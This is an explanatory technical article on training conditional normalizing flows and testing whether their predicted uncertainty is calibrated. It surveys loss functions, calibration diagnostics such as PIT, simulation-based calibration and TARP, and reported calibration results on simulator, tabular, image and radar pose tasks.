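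Suppose 70% of cars turn left and 30% turn right, and a model has the correct peaks but the wrong weights. Weighting the turns 50–50 raises the loss by 0.08, and weighting them 90–10 raises it by 0.15. As the weight on right turns approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, because the model assigns almost no density to the cars that do turn right. Training therefore pushes the model to cover every outcome that occurs.

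This behavior depends on the direction of the divergence. In *Amortized Localized Posterior Inference for Model Calibration*, Luweh Adjim Ngarti, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) train a conditional flow by minimizing KL(q‖p) instead. Here x is a set of ocean model parameters and c is the surface weather. They can evaluate the target density up to a constant, so they draw samples from the flow and compare the two densities at those samples. With this loss, putting everything on the left turn would give a divergence of only about 0.36. In *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) warn that this loss can make a model collapse onto a single peak.

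Most inputs occur only once in the data, but Dax and colleagues explain that the model can learn p(x|c) from many nearby inputs instead, provided that p(x|c) changes smoothly with c. In one of their examples, 30 of 2,000 simulated inputs were close to the input of interest. A conditional model trained on all 2,000 was more accurate at that input than a model fitted to those 30 alone.

The argument depends on having enough data, a model that can represent the true density, and an optimizer that finds the best parameters. If the model is too simple, like the single Gaussian at the junction, training can only reach the smallest average divergence the model allows. The argument also requires inputs and outcomes to follow the same joint distribution when the model is used as they did in training. The loss does not constrain the density for inputs that never occur in training.

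The loss alone does not show how close the model is to the optimum, because the entropy term is normally unknown. A loss of 1.5 might be nearly perfect for one problem and poor for another. The loss also depends on the units of the data. Recording positions in centimeters instead of meters adds ln 100, about 4.6, per coordinate. Dax and colleagues therefore use the loss only to compare models trained on the same data.

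### Joint training or a frozen encoder

In two-stage training, a pretrained encoder with fixed weights replaces the conditioning network, and the flow learns from the encoder's features. This takes less compute because the features are computed only once, and the encoder can learn from far more data than the paired examples available for training the flow. *You Only Flow Once* (Mueller, Hoefler and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate body poses from radar.

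The encoder's original task may not have required the information that the flow needs. Suppose an encoder learned to predict the average sideways position. A car that will stop at the junction and a car equally likely to turn either way both have an average of 0, so the encoder could give them the same features. If the two cases are equally common, the best possible flow would predict a 50% chance of stopping and a 25% chance of each turn for both cars. These probabilities would be calibrated on average but wrong for each car.

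In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) compared TabPFN, a frozen encoder pretrained on synthetic tables, with a smaller network trained from scratch together with the flow. They used the same type of spline flow, 64 features and 10,000 simulated pairs for both, and measured accuracy by how well a classifier could tell the flow's samples from reference samples. The frozen encoder did better on most of the tasks with results for both.

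Simple linear models could often recover the center, spread and quantiles of each component of x from the frozen features. But on the harder tasks, the samples did not reproduce how the components vary together. On the three time-series tasks, the classifier's median accuracy was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is that the encoder produced its features by predicting one component at a time, which does not directly reward representing dependence between components. The jointly trained model also did poorly on several of these tasks, so freezing the features was not the only problem.

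Training the encoder jointly with the flow avoids a mismatch between their tasks, but the encoder has to learn everything from the available pairs, and a large one can memorize them. Instability in the flow also affects the encoder. Li and Tang note that the logarithm in the loss can destabilize training, especially when the true density is very concentrated.

Joint training also requires the conditioning network to read only c. If it also compressed the outcome x, it would change the distribution that the flow has to learn, and it could lower the loss without limit by mapping every outcome to the same point.

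### The flow-matching loss

Flow matching trains a continuous flow without the many small steps that each likelihood would require. *Conditional Flow Matching for Bayesian Posterior Inference* (2025) gives a simple version based on straight lines. For each pair, draw noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, and mark the point x_t = (1 − t)z + tx on the line from the noise to the outcome. The velocity along this line is x − z, and the loss is the squared error in predicting it:

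L_FM = E ‖ v(x_t, t, c) − (x − z) ‖²

Computing the loss for a pair takes one evaluation of the velocity network v and requires no determinant or inverse. The gradient still passes through v into the conditioning network, so joint training works as before.

Squared error trains the network to predict the average velocity of all the lines that pass through the same point at the same time. The earlier single prediction at the junction was useless because squared error averaged outcomes instead of velocities. At time 0, every point heads toward the average outcome, 8 meters to the left. By time 0.5, nearly all the lines passing 10 meters to the left belong to cars that turned left, so the average velocity there is about −20 and carries points on to the left-hand peak. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that this average velocity is the unique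 minimizer of the loss, and that following it reproduces the true p(x|c).

The guarantee is weaker when the velocity is only approximately right. *Flow Matching for Scalable Simulation-Based Inference* (Dax, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the divergence KL(p‖q) is at most a constant times the square root of the mean squared velocity error, if both velocity fields are smooth enough. Neural networks may not meet this condition, and without it the divergence can be large even when the velocity error is small. The velocity error is also unknown in practice, because the loss includes the scatter of the lines around their average and so stays above zero even for a perfect model.

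Because the velocity network's design is flexible, Dax, Buchholz and colleagues could devote more of the network to processing c. When they inferred the properties of gravitational-wave sources, their model trained in 30% less time than a comparable layered flow and gave more accurate results.

The trained model still needs many steps to draw each sample or compute each density. *Conditional Mean Flows* (Arruda, Hasenauer and Radev, 2026) reduces the number of steps by learning the map over longer stretches of time. Its one-step density estimates had errors comparable to those of flow matching with 200 steps.

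### Training on simulated pairs

In many sciences, a simulator can turn hidden parameters into an observation, but researchers need to infer the parameters from the observation. Neural posterior estimation treats the parameters as the outcome x and the observation as the input c. It draws x from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone sees the data, and runs the simulator to produce c. A conditional flow trained on many such pairs approximates the posterior, p(x|c), without requiring a formula for the probability of c given x.

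This training is "amortized", meaning that one long training run serves any number of later observations. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) uses this approach to infer the properties of pairs of stars. Training typically takes 10 to 15 hours, after which each new pair needs only a pass through the networks.

The prior also determines how often each kind of case appears in training. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) points out that the choice of prior controls which parameter values dominate the loss, and therefore where the model is most reliable. A researcher interested in a single observation can instead train in rounds, drawing new parameters from the previous round's posterior. The researcher must then correct the loss or the samples for the changed prior, and the model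 no longer works equally well for all observations.

A fast simulator can nearly satisfy the assumption of unlimited data. Kühmichel and colleagues distinguish online training, which simulates new pairs for every step, from offline training, which reuses a fixed set. Their online example uses 320,000 pairs once each, while their offline example uses 1,024 pairs 50 times each. They say online training is not susceptible to overfitting.

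More simulations do not help if the simulator is wrong, because the network learns the simulator's p(x|c). Kühmichel and colleagues warn that when real data differ from the simulations, the network may not even return the posterior that the simulator implies. One remedy they describe is to add outliers to the simulated data, which makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

### Early stopping, validation and noise

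A flexible flow trained on a fixed set of pairs can keep lowering its training loss by placing narrower and narrower spikes of probability on the recorded outcomes. Researchers therefore set aside some pairs for validation and stop training when the average log-likelihood on these no longer improves. For the model of eclipsing stars, 10% of the training data was set aside, and training stopped after five passes through the rest without improvement in this average.

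*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) shows that early stopping largely determines the width of the predicted distributions. It also shows that the stopping point that gives the best likelihood can be a compromise between an accurate center and an accurate spread.

Some researchers add other criteria for choosing the final model. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference of Relativistic Mean-Field Couplings for Neutron-Star Equations of State* (2026) describes a model that trains for up to 500 passes through the data, stopping early after 120 without improvement. A further check draws 2,048 samples for each of up to 512 validation cases, and the final model is selected by a composite score.

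Training can also fail abruptly when an outcome lands where the model assigns almost no density. If the car predicted at −18 with a spread of 4 had turned right and ended up at 20, its latent code would be 9.5 and the derivative for ln σ would be −89, about 200 times larger than in the worked example. Dax, Heimel and Louppe recommend rescaling each component of x to mean 0 and variance 1, so that the initial noise already covers the data. They also suggest capping large gradients and lowering the learning rate (the step size) toward the end of training.

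When outcomes are rounded, as pixel values are to whole numbers, a flow can make its loss arbitrarily low, even on validation data, by placing a narrow spike of density on each possible value. Winkler and colleagues prevent this by adding uniform noise to the pixel values, which spreads each one over an interval one unit wide. The average log-density over that interval can't exceed the logarithm of the total probability in it, so spikes no longer lower the loss.

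Noise much larger than the rounding also discourages spikes on individual outcomes, but the flow then learns the blurred distribution. At the junction, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 meter would increase each peak's standard deviation from 2 meters to about 2.24.

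## How can one test whether the predicted uncertainty is right?

A model predicts a whole density for each input, but each test case supplies only one outcome. If the model gives a 70% chance that a car will turn left and the car turns right, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Tests therefore pool many held-out pairs (c, x) and compare how often outcomes land in different parts of their predicted densities with how often the model predicts they will.

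### One-dimensional outcomes

When x is a single number, the standard tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gives to values below the actual outcome:

u = ∫ p(x′|c) dx′, integrated from −∞ to x

Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with a mean 20 meters to the left and a standard deviation of 2 meters, and the car ends up 18 meters to the left. That is one standard deviation to the right of the mean, so 84% of the predicted probability lies to the left of the outcome and u = 0.84. If the predicted densities are correct, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so 10% of outcomes land in each tenth of their predicted distributions. In a one-dimensional flow with an increasing map, u depends only on the latent code, and it is uniform exactly when the latent codes follow a standard Gaussian.

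The shape of the histogram of u shows how the predicted distribution is wrong. If the predicted spread is half the true spread, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped, with about 26% of cases in each of the outermost tenths. If the predicted spread is twice the true spread, the histogram peaks in the middle, with only about 0.5% of cases in each outermost tenth. If the predictions are too low, high values of u are too common and the histogram slopes upward.

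A reliability curve plots the observed coverage of central intervals against their stated probability, so a calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve falls below the diagonal, and an underconfident model's rises above it. The 90% intervals contain 59% of outcomes in the overconfident example and 99.9% in the underconfident one. Some papers instead plot the fraction of u values below each level. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) illustrates that in this version a wrong spread gives an S-shaped curve that crosses the diagonal, while a bias pushes the curve to one side.

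Chance also makes histograms uneven, so Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, add a band that should contain 99% of the bars if u is uniform. They suggest about 20 test cases per bar.

### Several dimensions

Points in several dimensions have no natural order, and the predicted probability that every coordinate is below its actual value isn't uniformly distributed even for a perfect model. With two independent coordinates, this probability is the product of two independent uniform numbers, which is below 0.1 in 33% of cases rather than 10%.

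Most tests reduce each outcome to a single number and compare it with the same number computed for samples from the model. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2025) treats several tests as versions of this approach. A correct model passes whichever number is used, but a wrong model can also pass if the number leaves out the part the model gets wrong.

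The simplest reduction is to look at one coordinate at a time. This is how researchers usually apply simulation-based calibration, the method of Talts and colleagues for models that infer a simulator's parameters:

1. Draw parameters x from the prior and run the simulator to get c.
2. Draw L samples from the model's density given c.
3. Count how many samples have a lower value of the chosen coordinate than x does.
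4. Repeat many times and check that the counts are uniform from 0 to L.

The count estimates u from samples alone, so it also works for flows whose densities take a lot of computation. Without a simulator, held-out pairs can replace the first step.

Per-coordinate tests do not check the dependence between coordinates. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) tests a model that has the right distribution for each of two quantities but treats them as independent, when their true correlation is 0.8. The model passes both per-coordinate tests, but tests of the sum, difference and product all reveal the error. Its 90% interval for the sum contains only 78% of true values, and its 90% interval for the difference contains over 99.9%.

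### Tests of the whole outcome

A highest-density region is the smallest region that holds a stated probability. It consists of all points where the density exceeds some threshold, so at the junction it would be two strips. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the average coverage of these regions to diagnose overconfidence. One can run the test without constructing the region, by finding the fraction of the model's samples that have a higher density than the actual outcome. The outcome is inside the 90% region if this fraction is below 90%.

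This test uses only the height of the density, so it can't distinguish between places where the density is equally high. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a car turns left and a 50% chance that it turns right, with the correct peaks, but every car turns left. The highest-density regions still have the right coverage at every level, because the cars' distances from the center of the nearest peak are distributed as the model predicts.

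The latent-norm test of Dheur and Ben Taieb uses the length of the latent code, ‖f(x; c)‖. If the flow is correct and its base distribution is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this length follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. In the worked example of a coupling layer, the outcome (3, 5) had the latent code (1, 2), whose length is 2.24. In two dimensions, 92% of samples from a standard Gaussian are shorter than that, so the outcome is just outside the 90% region. If the flow is correct, the cumulative probabilities of the lengths under the chi distribution are uniform. Dheur and Ben Taieb measure the error as the average gap between the reliability curve of these probabilities and the diagonal. This average ranges from 0 to 0.5.

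The test needs one inverse pass per case and no samples, but it ignores the direction of the latent code. In the example where every car turns left, all the codes are negative, but their lengths still follow the right distribution. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes a stricter check for flows, which tests whether the coordinates of the code are each Gaussian and independent of each other.

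Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) introduced TARP ("Tests of Accuracy with Random Points") in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*. For each test case, TARP picks a random reference point and finds the fraction of the model's samples that are closer to that point than the actual outcome is. These fractions should be uniform across test cases. An overconfident model produces too many near 0 and 1, and an underconfident model too many near one half. Lemos and colleagues proved that a model with correct coverage for every possible way of choosing the reference points, including ways that depend on c, must have the right density. They also constructed a bias that TARP detects but highest-density coverage can't. In a test with 256-dimensional outcomes, TARP needed only 500 cases to distinguish an exact sampler from a slightly biased one.

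In practice, a TARP test uses only one way of choosing its reference points, so two errors can cancel. Suppose x has 100 coordinates that average zero over all inputs, and the reference points are also scattered around zero. For one input, the true density is centered at a squared distance of 80 from zero and has a variance of 0.2 per coordinate, so the average squared distance of real outcomes from zero is 80 + 20 = 100. A model that places the center too far out, at a squared distance of 90, and halves the variance gets the same average, 90 + 10 = 100. Its samples are then as far from the reference points, on average, as the real outcomes are. Regier suggests that such errors can offset each other when the true density is much narrower than the prior. In an experiment of this kind, an overconfident model had the best TARP score.

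The reduced chi-square compares squared errors with predicted variances:

χ² = average over test cases of (1/d) Σ_j (x_j − m_j)² / s_j²

m_j and s_j² are the mean and variance that the model predicts for coordinate j given c. The result is 1 if the predicted variances match the actual squared errors, above 1 if they are too small and below 1 if they are too large. A value of 1.5 means the predicted standard deviations are typically about 18% too small. But the statistic doesn't measure the shape of the density or the dependence between coordinates, and errors in different coordinates can cancel. It is also sensitive to outliers. In one experiment, Regier left a run out of the average because a single extreme test case dominated the statistic.

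The table shows these measures for three wrong models of the original 70–30 junction. The last column shows how much higher each model's average negative log-likelihood is than the true density's.

| Model | Inside 90% highest-density region | Latent code inside central 90% | Reduced chi-square | Extra negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad Gaussian with the right mean and variance | 96% | 96% | 1.00 | 1.61 |
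| Right peaks, weighted 50–50 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Right weights, peaks half as wide as they should be | 60% | 74% | 1.01 | 0.81 |

The reduced chi-square is close to 1 for all three models. In the third model, the distance between the peaks makes up almost all of the variance, so the error in their width barely affects the reduced chi-square. Neither coverage test detects the wrong weights in the second model, but a PIT histogram would, because 70% of the u values would be below one half.

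### Average and input-by-input calibration

All the tests so far average over inputs. Suppose half of the cars approach the junction in dry weather and half in rain. The model's 90% regions contain 99% of outcomes in dry weather but only 81% in rain. The average is 90%, so the model passes. In rain, however, cars are outside their regions 19% of the time, almost twice as often as the model predicts.

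If R(c) is the predicted 90% region for input c, average calibration at this level requires P(x ∈ R(c)) = 90% over all pairs (x, c). Input-by-input calibration requires P(x ∈ R(c) | c) = 90% for every c. Only input-by-input calibration justifies relying on the stated probability for a particular input.

Zhao and colleagues proved that PIT values can be uniform overall without being uniform for each input whenever a model predicts the correct density given only part of the information in c. The climatological forecaster, which ignored the weather, is an extreme case. In a less extreme example, they generated outcomes that depended equally on two correlated features and trained a model on only one. Its PIT histogram looked uniform even though its predictions were too high for some inputs and too low for others.

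One remedy is to test a quantity that depends on c. Suppose 70% of cars turn left, 30% turn right, and all of them signal correctly, but the model ignores the signal and always predicts the 70/30 split. The PIT values for position are then uniform, but those for distance toward the signaled side are not. None fall below 0.3, and values above 0.7 are twice as common as they should be, because the errors for left-signaling and right-signaling cars add up instead of canceling.

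Modrák and colleagues proved that any wrong model fails for at least one quantity of this kind. The ideal choice is the ratio of the true density to the predicted one, but computing it requires knowing the true density. As a practical substitute, they recommend the probability of the input given the outcome, p(c|x), although many simulators have no formula for it. When their model ignored the data completely, checking this quantity revealed the error within a handful of simulations. When the model ignored one of three data points, it took about 20 simulations, but when it ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations.

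TARP can detect the same problem if its reference points depend on c. Lemos and colleagues used 500 simulated cases to test a model that always returned the prior. The model passed when they chose the reference points independently of the data, but failed when they placed each point near the first observed value.

### Local coverage tests

Calibration is hard to test for each individual input because a dataset rarely contains two outcomes for the same c. Splitting the test cases into groups, such as dry and rainy, helps if someone already knows which groups matter. But as Modrák and colleagues point out, each group then has fewer cases, and testing many groups produces more false alarms.

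Zhao and colleagues instead estimate coverage as a smooth function of the input. For each level α, they train a regression model to predict from c the probability that the PIT value is below α. If the density is correct, this probability should be α at every input. The test statistic at an input is the squared difference between the predicted probability and α, averaged over a grid of levels. To estimate how large this statistic would be by chance, they repeatedly replace the PIT values with uniform random numbers and retrain the regression. The predicted probabilities also show whether the density at that input is too narrow, too wide or off-center.

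They applied the test to a mixture density network that inferred the orientation of galaxies from simulated images. The network had the lowest held-out loss of the versions they tried. It generally fitted the round galaxies well, and these made up 90% of the data, but its predictions for the elongated 10% were severely biased.

*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs (c, x) from pairs in which a sample from the model replaces x. If the model is correct at some input, the best possible classifier cannot distinguish the two there, so it gives every sample a probability of one half. For a conditional flow, the classifier can instead compare the latent codes of real outcomes with fresh Gaussian noise, again alongside c. This version takes less computation because researchers can use classifiers trained on noise alone to measure how much the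 result varies by chance, and can reuse those classifiers for any flow on the same task.

Both methods depend on a second model that can be wrong. A regression that is too smooth will average over a small group of badly predicted inputs, and a weak classifier may output a probability of one half because it failed to learn the difference. Linhart and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes an optimal classifier and unlimited data, which are never available in practice. In Regier's experiment, a related classifier test gave almost the same result for every model, although the models' log-likelihoods differed greatly.

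Local tests also miss errors that don't affect the quantity they use. When the output has several coordinates, Zhao and colleagues apply their method to one-dimensional summaries or to highest-density regions, but those regions can have correct coverage at an input even if the predicted density there is wrong. Checking many inputs means running many tests, so they recommend a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the inputs flagged.

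### How many cases rare events need

Safety decisions often concern regions that outcomes should almost never leave. Suppose 0.1% of outcomes should fall outside a model's 99.9% regions, but 0.2% actually do. Among 10,000 independent test cases, the expected number outside is then 20 instead of 10. The standard deviation of each count is roughly the square root of its expected value, so about 4 for the expected count of 20 and 3 for the expected count of 10.

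Testing 10,000 cases is just enough to tell a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% most of the time. If a tester rejects the model after more than 15 misses, a model with the stated rate of 0.1% fails about 5% of the time, and one with twice that rate still passes about 16% of the time. With only 1,000 cases, the expected numbers of misses are 1 and 2, and the test can barely distinguish the two rates, because a model with the higher rate would produce no more than one miss about 41% of the time. Even if there are no misses, it takes about 3,000 cases to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

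With 1,000 test cases, you can measure the coverage of a 90% region to within about one percentage point. But good results at 90% don't show that the model is reliable at 99.9%, where the shape of the tails matters much more.

Testing the rate of a rare event under a rare condition requires many more cases. If 1% of the cars approach on ice, 10,000 cases include only 100 of them, with an expected 0.1 misses at the stated rate. Matching the precision of the original test for icy roads alone would take a million cases. The cases also need to come from many drives, because 10,000 successive moments from a few drives contain much less information than 10,000 separate drives.

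The number of samples drawn from the model also limits which probabilities can be tested. The true value's rank among 99 samples has only 100 possible values, so it can't resolve probabilities below 1%. A test at 99.9% needs at least 999 samples per case, or a method such as the latent-norm test that computes the probability directly.

### What held-out log-likelihood adds

Unlike coverage, the average log-likelihood on held-out data rewards sharpness as well as calibration, so it can show which of two models is closer to the true density even when their coverage is the same. Regier's tables include a problem with 200 coordinates where the prior and the exact density both have a reduced chi-square of 1. Their log-likelihoods are −284 and −123, so the exact density typically gives the true value about 2.2 times as much density per coordinate as the prior does.

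A coverage test and the log-likelihood can rank two models in opposite order. Delaunoy inferred the strength of gravity and the drag on a falling feather from simulated fall times. With 1,000 test cases, simulation-based calibration rejected the neural posterior estimation model (p = 0.00003) but not a classifier-based model (p = 0.22). Yet the rejected model had the higher log-likelihood, 1.55 compared with 0.90, so it typically gave the true parameters about 1.9 times as much density. The p-value measures the evidence that a model is imperfect, not how far it is from the truth. The ranks used in the calibration test also depended only on the product of gravity and drag, so the test could miss errors in how the model separated the two.

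The log-likelihood doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events change it only slightly. If a model gives 0.1% probability to a region that actually contains 0.2% of outcomes, and is otherwise correct, its average log-likelihood falls by only about 0.0004. With 10,000 test cases, the random error in that difference is about 0.0003.

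## How well calibrated are conditional flows in practice?

Measured calibration errors range from undetectable to nearly the largest possible. Flows trained on tens of thousands of examples to predict two-dimensional outcomes are sometimes almost perfectly calibrated. With only a few hundred examples, their predicted probabilities are usually off by around 10 percentage points or more. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for flows with no correction after training.

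### Overconfidence on simulator problems

Hermans and colleagues first published their comparison of simulation-based methods on seven simulators in 2021. The simulators included models of predators and prey, a queue of customers and the signal from two colliding black holes. Each method inferred up to three parameters from each simulated observation. Neural posterior estimation did this with a conditional flow. Other methods trained a classifier or kept the parameters whose simulated output resembled the observation.

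For neural posterior estimation, one study trained five flows at each of several simulation budgets, from 1,024 to 131,072. It then measured the coverage of the flows' highest-density regions on at least 5,000 new simulated cases, for stated probabilities from 5% to 95%.

Every method, including the flows, was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many simulations did not reliably remove it. A flawed simulator can't explain this, because the training and test cases came from the same simulator. The study predates the use of flow matching for such problems, so its results apply to older kinds of flow.

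Methods that train in rounds, focusing on a single observation, were especially prone to overconfidence at small budgets, the situation they were designed for. They are also hard to check because they must be retrained for each test observation, whereas a flow trained once for all observations can be tested on thousands of new cases without retraining. Hermans and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations at each budget. Evaluating one such method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for a method trained once.

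They consider overconfidence the more serious error in science, because a region that is too small can rule out the true parameter value, while one that is too large only fails to rule out some false values.

An ensemble that averaged the densities of five independently trained flows consistently had higher coverage than a single flow did on average. Suppose the left-hand peak at the junction has a true standard deviation of 2 meters, but each flow predicts 1.5 meters. If the flows' predicted centers vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 meters, that peak in the averaged density has a standard deviation of about 2 meters.

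However, averaging widens the predictions whether or not they were too narrow, and some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each member on a different random resample of the simulations did not always raise coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest this is because each member then learns from fewer distinct simulations.

Delaunoy, one of the two lead authors, returned to these results in a thesis dated 2024 and posted online in 2026. The thesis develops two ways to reduce overconfidence during training. "Balancing" adds a term to the loss that favors cautious predictions, and the resulting models were often underconfident or close to calibrated. The other approach uses Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. It needs no extra term in the loss and can work with few simulations, which helps when each simulation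 takes a lot of computation.

### More data, fewer outputs

Dheur and Ben Taieb measured the calibration of two flows on 29 tabular datasets with 103 to 50,000 rows and outcomes of 2 to 16 numbers. For each of 10 random splits, they trained on 65% of the rows, validated on 20% and tested on 15%. One was a convex potential flow, whose map is the gradient of a convex function, and the other was a masked autoregressive flow built from splines.

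Their main measure was the latent calibration error, the average gap in the latent-norm test. An error of 0.14 means an average gap of 14 percentage points, and the largest possible error is 0.5. The table groups their results by dataset size and gives the median for each group.

| Rows in the dataset | Number of datasets | Numbers in x | Median error, convex potential flow | Median error, autoregressive flow |
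|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103–768 | 9 | 2–16 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1,060–10,000 | 12 | 2–16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 15,656–50,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The convex potential flow's largest error was 0.29, on the smallest dataset, and the autoregressive flow's was 0.31. The autoregressive flow had the larger error on 19 of the 29 datasets. These errors have no sign, so they do not show whether the flows were overconfident or underconfident.

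Calibration error is lower on larger datasets partly because they have more test cases. The smallest dataset leaves only about 15, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.08 by chance. With 7,500 test cases, the chance error is about 0.004. On one dataset with 50,000 rows, the two flows had errors of 0.006 and 0.004, close to the lowest the test can measure. But most of the errors on the small datasets are too large to be due to chance alone.

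Many rows don't guarantee low errors. On a blog dataset that also has 50,000 rows and two outputs, the errors were 0.12 and 0.17. This dataset has 269 input features, while the others of that size have one to four, so the flow may have had more difficulty learning how the density depends on c. All eight of the largest datasets also have two outputs, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of more data from that of fewer outputs.

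A flow can have a moderate latent calibration error and still do badly on other measures. On the jura dataset (359 rows), the autoregressive flow had a latent calibration error of 0.13, but its equivalent error for highest-density regions was 0.32. On the rf1 dataset, the convex potential flow had a latent calibration error of only 0.06, but its average negative log-likelihood was about 2,190, with a standard error of 1,800. Such a large and unstable average probably comes from a few outcomes to which the flow gave almost no density. A coverage test counts each of these outcomes as a single miss, however far it falls outside the predicted region.

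*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Regression using Contextualised Normalizing Flows* (Sosa Marco, Kirwan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for outcomes that are a single number. The method adds a spline flow to an already trained network, and the flow learns the distribution of that network's errors. The flow's input consists of the network's internal features and the mean and variance of its predictions over 50 runs with random parts switched off. The variance is a rough indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

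The paper tested the method on six standard datasets with 506 to 63,600 rows, plus two artificial ones, and concluded that it was well calibrated. Its coverage was competitive with conformal prediction, and its intervals were narrower. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to adjust intervals to a chosen average coverage. The flow needed no held-out data for calibration, but it learned from the same examples as the original network, which may make smaller errors on those examples than on new ones.

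### An image flow near the maximum error

Dheur and Ben Taieb also tested TarFlow, a large flow that generates pictures of animals. The input c is one of three labels (cat, dog or wild animal), and the outcome is an image made of 196,608 numbers. Its latent calibration error was 0.47, almost the maximum.

This figure can't be compared with those for the tables, because the same mistake produces a larger error when there are more outputs. If a flow with a Gaussian base underestimates the spread of every coordinate by 20%, its latent calibration error is about 0.11 for an outcome of two numbers and 0.31 for one of 16 numbers. With 196,608 numbers, almost all latent codes should have a length within 1% of 443. Making every code less than half a percent too long would be enough to give an error of 0.47.

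The measure therefore can't distinguish small mistakes from large ones in an image flow. TarFlow was trained on images with added noise, and the error of 0.47 is for test images with the same noise. On clean images the error was 0.49, even though the paper's text describes the flow as less miscalibrated there. The likelihoods differ much more. Correcting the code lengths saved 0.39 bits per dimension on the clean images but only 0.01 on the noisy ones, so the original mismatch was probably far worse on the clean images.

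### New people and new environments

Mueller and colleagues tested whether calibration holds for people and places not in the training data. Their flow estimates body poses from radar, which returns a sparse cloud of points that could fit many different poses. The outcome x is the three-dimensional position of 17 or 26 points on the body, so it has 51 or 78 numbers. For each moment, they drew 200 poses from the flow and used them to build an interval for each coordinate.

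The experiments used three datasets. MM-Fi contains more than 320,000 frames of 40 people in four environments, while mmRadPose and mRI contain 12 and 20 people, respectively, doing mostly rehabilitation exercises. The table shows the percentage of true coordinates inside the predicted intervals. The last column is for mmDiff, a diffusion model.

| Test | Flow, 50% intervals | Flow, 90% intervals | Flow, 95% intervals | mmDiff, 95% intervals |
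|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Fi, random split | 58% | 90% | 94% | 65% |
| MM-Fi, new people | 60% | 91% | 95% | 64% |
| MM-Fi, hardest new environment | 53% | 85% | 90% | 51% |
| mmRadPose, new people | 48% | 84% | 89% | 56% |
| mRI, new people | 48% | 83% | 89% | 55% |

On the random split, the flow's 95% intervals were almost exactly right, but its 50% intervals were too wide. In the last three tests, 10% to 11% of coordinates fell outside the 95% intervals, about twice the expected 5%. With each of the other three MM-Fi environments as the new one, coverage was 93% to 95%. The mmRadPose test set contains only two people, so its result is less certain than one would expect from the number of frames.

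The flow's intervals were much wider than mmDiff's, with an average predicted standard deviation of 5.5 centimeters on the random split, compared with 1.8 for mmDiff. The extra width was justified because mmDiff's intervals missed so many coordinates. But mmDiff is a weak comparison, because its designers intended it to produce a single pose, and Mueller and colleagues turned on its random sampling to get a distribution. All its samples start from the same rough pose, which may be one reason they are so similar.

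The 95% intervals of a second diffusion model, which starts from random noise, had 59% to 78% coverage across all the tests. Those of a simpler Gaussian model with the same encoder as the flow had 71% to 82% coverage. So the flow's advantage extends beyond mmDiff, although the comparison depends on how well each model was tuned. Mueller and colleagues chose some settings of their own model partly for good calibration on three people held out from the MM-Fi training data.

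The flow's 90% coverage in the hardest new environment overstates how well its predicted uncertainty adjusted to larger errors. Its average position error there was 8.2 centimeters, 32% higher than on the random split, but its average predicted standard deviation was only 7% higher. Coverage stayed as high as it did partly because the intervals had been somewhat too wide on familiar data.

Mueller and colleagues summarize calibration by the root-mean-square gap between stated and observed probabilities. Surprisingly, this gap was smallest in the hardest new environment, at 0.025, compared with 0.038 on the random split. It was smaller because the larger position errors there lowered the coverage of the 50% intervals toward 50%. They also lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals further below 95%, but this affected the average less. Someone who cares about large errors would prefer the calibration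 on the random split, despite its larger gap.

All these figures pool results from individual coordinates, so they could hide intervals that are too narrow for the hands, which return weak radar signals, and too wide for the torso. They are also weak evidence of whether the flow predicts the whole pose correctly. If 51 coordinates had independent errors and perfectly calibrated 95% intervals, all 51 would fall inside their intervals in only 7% of frames. Real errors are not independent, because an arm moves as a unit, so the true share is probably higher.

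Calibration also depended on the flow's design, and the effect differed between datasets. Increasing the number of coupling layers from 8 to 12 reduced the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.026 for new people in MM-Fi, but raised it from 0.056 to 0.113 on mmRadPose. The average position error changed by only 2% to 3% in both cases, so checking it alone would not have revealed the change in calibration.

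### When the test data overlap with the training data

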